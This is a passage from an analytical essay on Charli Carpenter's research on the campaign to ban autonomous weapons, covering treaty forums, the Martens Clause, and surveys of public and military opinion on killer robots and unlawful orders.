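Carpenter answered as a political scientist, explaining that campaigners pick the part of an argument that will work on a particular audience, and that Human Rights Watch's mandate ties it to human rights and humanitarian law. Other groups would bring other arguments, and campaigns often change their case over time. She said she found some of the objections to these weapons more compelling than others, but did not say which. Her reply explains why Human Rights Watch argued as it did, but does not refute Mark's objection that an argument that depends on what machines cannot do gets weaker as the machines improve.

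Carpenter later took a side. In an article that drew on her own polling, she wrote that those urging caution about unmanned military technology were "on firmer ground" than the optimists, both on the practical questions and on whether it is wrong in principle to leave life-and-death decisions to machines. This is not a call for a ban, but the campaign's website lists her *Foreign Affairs* article, *Beware the Killer Robots*, among its resources.

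### Did science fiction help?

In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter defended the campaign against the charge that it was frightening people with Hollywood stories. She pointed out that journalists had been using the Terminator to illustrate reports on military robots since at least 2007, well before any campaign existed. The association with the Terminator had delayed the campaign, because advocates had turned the scientists away partly for fear of ridicule. That fear came from the subject's reputation, so it would have deterred a badly connected organisation as much as a gatekeeper.

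Carpenter had watched governments discuss the weapons at the United Nations in Geneva that May. She reported that no campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or the Terminator from the floor, and that the speakers who brought up science fiction were trying to make the campaign look hysterical. The campaigners used the term "killer robots" only with the public and spoke to diplomats about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament work, compared using the name "killer robots" to following advice from *Game of Thrones* that if someone calls you a name, you should wear it as armour.

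Carpenter (2016) took up the subject for an academic audience in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*. Scholars often claimed that popular culture affects world politics but had seldom investigated whether it does, so she drew on interviews with leading advocates and her own observation of campaign events. One idea began on her blog, where she suggested in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that jokes about robots help people in policy circles who disagree about a grim subject laugh together and keep talking.

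Rosert and Sauer are less sure that the name did the campaign more good than harm. They agree that it attracts the press, but it also makes the weapons sound imaginary, which helps governments that want to call the talks premature. Their larger criticism is that the campaign copied its strategy from the campaign against landmines. A landmine is a recognisable object that causes a recognisable injury, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, sometimes with no visible change. There were also no victims of autonomous weapons to photograph.

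They recommended arguing that a machine that kills people violates human dignity even if it never hits the wrong person. Mark had told Carpenter something similar eight years earlier. They also wanted a treaty that requires human control over weapons instead of banning a type of weapon. Such a treaty wouldn't have to define a killer robot, but it would have to define how much control is enough, a concept they admit is still fuzzy.

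### Leaving Geneva

Rosert and Sauer also disagreed with many campaigners about where to negotiate. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Rosert and Sauer proposed staying in the CCW and pressing for majority votes, though the states that benefit from consensus have good reason to defend it.

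Carpenter preferred to leave the CCW. In a 2015 post on Duck of Minerva, she had noted that disarmament groups often build new norms by keeping out the states that would veto them. She made the full case in early 2022, after a CCW review conference had agreed to little more than further talks. In World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, she argued that this failure would help the campaign. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions had each tried the CCW, failed, and then won a separate treaty led by a few willing governments, which could set their own rules and invite whom they liked. She thought the years in Geneva had still been useful because campaigners had met sympathetic diplomats there, but they now needed a government ready to host and pay for negotiations, as Canada had done for landmines. She named New Zealand, Austria and Germany as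 states in favour of new law.

Such a treaty would probably leave out the countries most likely to build the weapons. Carpenter answered that the earlier bans had changed the behaviour of even those states that never signed. The American record on landmines supports her. But five European countries bordering Russia decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty, so even signatories may reconsider when they feel threatened. Autonomous weapons are also harder to give up because they may decide battles, which landmines seldom do. Carpenter acknowledged other differences from the earlier campaigns, including the lack of documented harm and, citing Rosert and Sauer, campaigners' disagreements about what is wrong with the weapons.

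She ended by predicting that governments would meet again about a killer robot treaty in less than five years, and that the next meeting would not be in Geneva. The second prediction was wrong. Costa Rica and Austria hosted conferences on the subject in 2023 and 2024, but the CCW talks continued in Geneva and were still the main forum when the next review conference opened there in November 2026. A few days before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act decisively would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

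Governments at the conference agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026. This was some movement, since in 2019 Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen had counted the United States and Russia among the states that ruled out negotiating any new law on these weapons. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

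Carpenter had expected consensus to produce weak agreements, and this one does not settle whether the rules will be binding. But it also gives governments a reason to stay in Geneva while they work on the rules, which makes it harder to find a host for separate negotiations. If the rules turn out to be voluntary, campaigners will be in roughly the same position as the opponents of landmines in 1996, when Canada offered to host separate negotiations.

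## Surveys of the public and of soldiers

The campaign against killer robots also had a legal argument that depended on what ordinary people think. It came from the Martens Clause, which Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Governments there could not agree whether civilians who took up arms against an occupying army were lawful fighters, and the clause allowed them to sign a treaty anyway. Under the clause, principles that come from custom, humanity and "the requirements of the public conscience" still protect people in cases the written rules do not cover. The 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions has a newer version that refers to the "dictates of public conscience".

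No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so campaigners could argue that the clause applied. Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, read the clause as giving the public an explicit say, especially about new technologies. Lawyers disagree about its legal force. On a strong reading, a weapon that offends the public conscience is illegal for that reason alone, while on a weaker one, the clause means only that a weapon isn't automatically legal because no treaty prohibits it.

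Human Rights Watch used the clause in *Losing Humanity*, arguing that many people found the idea of such weapons shocking and that states should take their view into account. In openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*, Carpenter pointed out that the evidence for this public reaction was anecdotal. She was not yet saying whether she favoured a ban, but she could test the claim about public opinion.

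### What Americans said in 2013

Carpenter was new to survey research when she put two questions on a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, which ran from 10 to 12 May 2013, a few weeks after the campaign began. In the first question, printed in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013), she explained that people pilot drones remotely but that several nations were developing weapons that could choose targets and fire without a human in the loop. She then asked how people felt about this trend. Of the whole sample, 55 per cent were opposed, 39 per cent strongly and 16 per cent somewhat. A further 18 per cent were unsure, 16 per cent were somewhat in favour and 10 per cent were strongly in favour. In the second question, she asked about the campaign for a ban, which 53 per cent supported and 19 per cent opposed.

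She also tested whether the campaign's wording was frightening people. Half the sample read about "robotic weapons" and half about "lethal robots", and the second question mentioned "killer robots" to only half the respondents. The wording made almost no difference, and she concluded that people fear the weapons rather than the label. But "robotic weapons" and "lethal robots" are fairly similar terms, and with about 500 people reading each version, the survey could easily have missed a difference of five points.

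Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers, and had coded about half of the explanations when she published. Opponents most often wrote that a machine cannot judge a situation as well as a person can. Others mentioned accountability, empathy or malfunctions, and a significant number called the idea terrifying or repulsive. Many people who were unsure leaned towards caution. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops.

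A year later she presented these results at the CCW meeting in Geneva, where she spoke as a consultant to Article 36, a member of the campaign. She argued only that researchers could measure the public conscience if governments wanted to invoke it, and took no position on how much the Martens Clause should count. Critics had said that public opinion might reflect self-interest or hype. In a post for Good Authority, she answered that three of the four most common themes among opponents were humanity, moral conscience and civilians, while supporters nearly always appealed to the national interest. Hardly anyone thought robots might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers.

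How strongly this supports the campaign depends on what people meant by their most common objection, that machines lack human judgement. Someone who gave that answer may have meant that no machine should ever decide to kill, or only that a machine would make too many mistakes. A person with the second view might accept a machine that made fewer mistakes, and the survey had no follow-up question to distinguish the two views.

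Carpenter highlighted the answers from the armed forces because some opponents of the ban campaign thought that only the military should make such decisions. UMass Amherst reported in *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013) that 73 per cent of active-duty personnel opposed the weapons and 65 per cent strongly opposed them. Opposition was 63 per cent among veterans and 62 per cent among military families. The release does not give the size of these groups. Active-duty troops made up about 0.6 per cent of American adults, so a sample of 1,000 that mirrored the population would have contained about six of them. Even with 20, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way, so the survey is poor evidence that serving troops were more opposed than anyone else. Veterans and military families are much more numerous, so their figures are probably more reliable.

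### Horowitz's challenge

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that this opposition would survive an argument in favour of the weapons. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he asked some people a version of Carpenter's question without any context. Others first read a scenario, such as one in which the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. He concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say that public opposition means autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause.

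Carpenter replied within weeks in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, a post on Duck of Minerva. She noted that among Horowitz's respondents who read no scenario, 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Horowitz had used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), but he and Carpenter both thought this result broadly confirmed hers. She added that 50 per cent were still strongly opposed after reading his scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with 48 per cent opposition among those who read no scenario and a finding that the scenarios increased support, so we can learn little from it about how far opinion moved.

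Her main complaint was that Horowitz had asked leading questions. His scenarios presented possible advantages as facts and left out the drawbacks that people had raised in her survey. She wrote that he would have been the first to object if she had told people the robots would malfunction and slaughter civilians. She thought the best guide to public opinion was what people say unprompted and the reasons they give. The clause refers to conscience, and a conscience is supposed to restrain people when breaking a rule would be useful. She cited research showing that most Americans opposed torture throughout the Bush administration, even when pollsters described cases in which it would work.

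Carpenter was less careful with a comparison to nuclear weapons. She wrote that a well-known study of support for nuclear strikes had not measured the effect of civilian deaths, but a reader pointed out that it had. The researchers had told some people that a nuclear strike on a weapons laboratory in Syria would kill 25,000 civilians but was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional strike, which would kill only 100. Fifty-two per cent were still willing to approve the nuclear strike. Mentioning civilian victims therefore does not always restore the moral objection, although Carpenter's argument had implied that it would.

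Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He argued that most people have not thought about autonomous weapons, so their first answers may be weakly held, and politicians will try to influence them with the kind of argument he had tested. He had told some people that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. Carpenter had already shown that people start out opposed, so he left out scenarios in which autonomous weapons were worse. He also thought that her plain question had problems, since a pacifist would oppose an autonomous weapon for being a weapon.

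Carpenter and Horowitz agreed that opposition to autonomous weapons shifts with the scenario, but disagreed about whether such a changeable opinion can count as public conscience. Carpenter told Horowitz in the comments that he had asked people "to turn their consciences off long enough to answer". But protecting soldiers' lives is a moral reason to accept the weapons as well as a practical one. Horowitz added in a longer reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, that nothing in the Martens Clause stops people from weighing consequences when they decide what is right.

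Carpenter is right that people can support a useful weapon without morally approving of it. Still, someone who would accept a robot that kills fewer civilians is using their conscience, so their opinion can count under the Martens Clause, but only as a judgement of the weapon they have in mind. Her 2013 survey showed that most Americans objected to fully autonomous weapons as they imagined them, since nobody knew then how such weapons would perform.

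### Fewer mistakes, more support

A later experiment tested the moral consideration that Carpenter said Horowitz had left out, the risk to civilians. For *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans in June 2022 about an imaginary UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander could attack a suspected training camp in a village with either a remotely piloted drone or one that chose its own target. When given no further information, only 7 per cent of respondents preferred the autonomous drone.

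Other groups read about the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents. When the risks were equal, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone were about twice as high as among people given no information. When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make the mistake, the odds were another ten times higher, which implies that roughly 60 per cent chose the autonomous one. A separate group of 300 people had guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for the piloted one. Much of the opposition therefore seems to come from a belief that the machines are inaccurate.

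This is difficult for the campaign because the concern for civilians that makes people oppose the weapons now could make them support more accurate ones later. That concern does not explain all of the opposition, though. Most respondents chose the piloted drone even when the risks were equal, and some wrote that only a human should decide to kill. Respondents also had to choose one of the two drones, so choosing the autonomous one does not show that they wanted armies to have it.

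Carpenter had said that her survey needed repeating outside the United States, since the drafters of the clause probably meant the conscience of the whole world. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid the polling company Ipsos to run similar surveys. In December 2018, 61 per cent of respondents in 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2019) reported. A second poll in December 2020 covered nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries and found 62 per cent opposed and 21 per cent in favour. Two-thirds of the opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line, and 42 per cent were worried about technical failures, according to Human Rights Watch. The samples in ten of the countries represented only richer people with internet access. The drone experiment also suggests that people may be quicker to name a moral line than to hold to it.

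Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, went further by asking about six military uses of AI. In January 2026, 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, rated each use on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom. People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions rated this system lower, but their objection hardly affected how they rated military AI overall. People's views on whether AI was good for society predicted their ratings much better, even for the autonomous system.

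These ratings do not show that opinion has softened since 2013, because the question was about a defensive system, which people may find easier to accept than the weapons in Carpenter's question. Distrust of machines' moral judgement is still common. In July 2026, 73 per cent of Americans told YouGov that they do not trust AI to make ethical decisions, and 11 per cent said they do.

### Would soldiers refuse?

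An active-duty respondent in 2013 wrote that humans are "the moral check on military actions". This is a strong argument against killer robots only if soldiers sometimes refuse to carry out atrocities. Carpenter studied whether they do in later surveys, though she did not design them to test the case against robots.

By then surveys had become one of her regular methods, and she was using experiments like the ones she had criticised. In 2018 she and Kevin Young published a survey experiment on whether science fiction affects opinion about killer robots, and gave their answer in the title as "Yes and No". In 2020 she and another scholar found that thinking about law and morality can make people more opposed to certain war crimes. After she founded the Human Security Lab, one of its Afghan studies had fathers think about the sex of their eldest child before answering questions about women's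 rights.

The Lab polled 818 active-duty American troops between 13 and 30 June 2025, soon after President Donald Trump sent troops to Los Angeles during protests over immigration arrests. Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, a doctoral student, reported the results in *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (The Conversation, 2025). American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly unlawful ones. Only 9 per cent of those polled said they would obey any order, another 9 per cent did not know, and 2 per cent had no comment. When the troops described unlawful orders in their own words, 26 per cent mentioned harming civilians. More cited international law than American law.

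The troops were more willing to accept a general duty to disobey unlawful orders than to refuse particular ones. Of those asked first whether they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 per cent said yes. Among those who first answered questions about the duty to disobey, 56 per cent, still a majority, said they would obey. In another part of the survey, a reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points. Carpenter and Santoso found it remarkable that so many would refuse, given how hard military culture makes it.

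Carpenter had told Horowitz to trust the answers people give without prompting. By that standard, 69 per cent is the better measure of what troops believe, and the drop to 56 per cent shows how easily a few questions can change their answers. She could reply that the law already requires soldiers to consider whether an order is lawful, so the questions only asked them to do their duty, whereas Horowitz's scenarios included factual claims about weapons that nobody had built. That is a good reason to teach troops about unlawful orders, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether it would persist under a direct command from a superior. Carpenter wrote, in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, that whether troops would actually disobey is "a murkier question".

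That month the Lab also surveyed 750 veterans and serving troops about the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The survey ran from 9 to 23 June, while Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. According to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*, 32 per cent wanted the president to keep this authority, 47 per cent would allow nuclear use only in limited and extreme circumstances, and 21 per cent would never allow it. Support for sole authority fell by 10 points over the three phases into which the Lab divided the survey.

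Carpenter suggested that the taboo against using nuclear weapons may be getting stronger. A 10-point fall is weak evidence for this. If the phases were about equal in size, each had roughly 250 respondents, and the margin of error for the difference between two phases would be about 8 points. People who answer a survey at once may also differ from those who answer a week later. And someone can lose confidence in a president's judgement without becoming more opposed to nuclear weapons.

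In this survey, 44 per cent of respondents also said they would comply with an order to take part in the nuclear bombing of a city, well below either figure in the poll of active-duty troops. Forty-two per cent would refuse, and 14 per cent chose "other", often explaining that they would ask for more information, protest or resign. The "other" option may account for some of the gap, and so may the mix of respondents. In a similar sample that the Human Security Lab surveyed in 2024, 47 per cent were 65 or older, according to its *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality*, and most people that age will never receive such an order.
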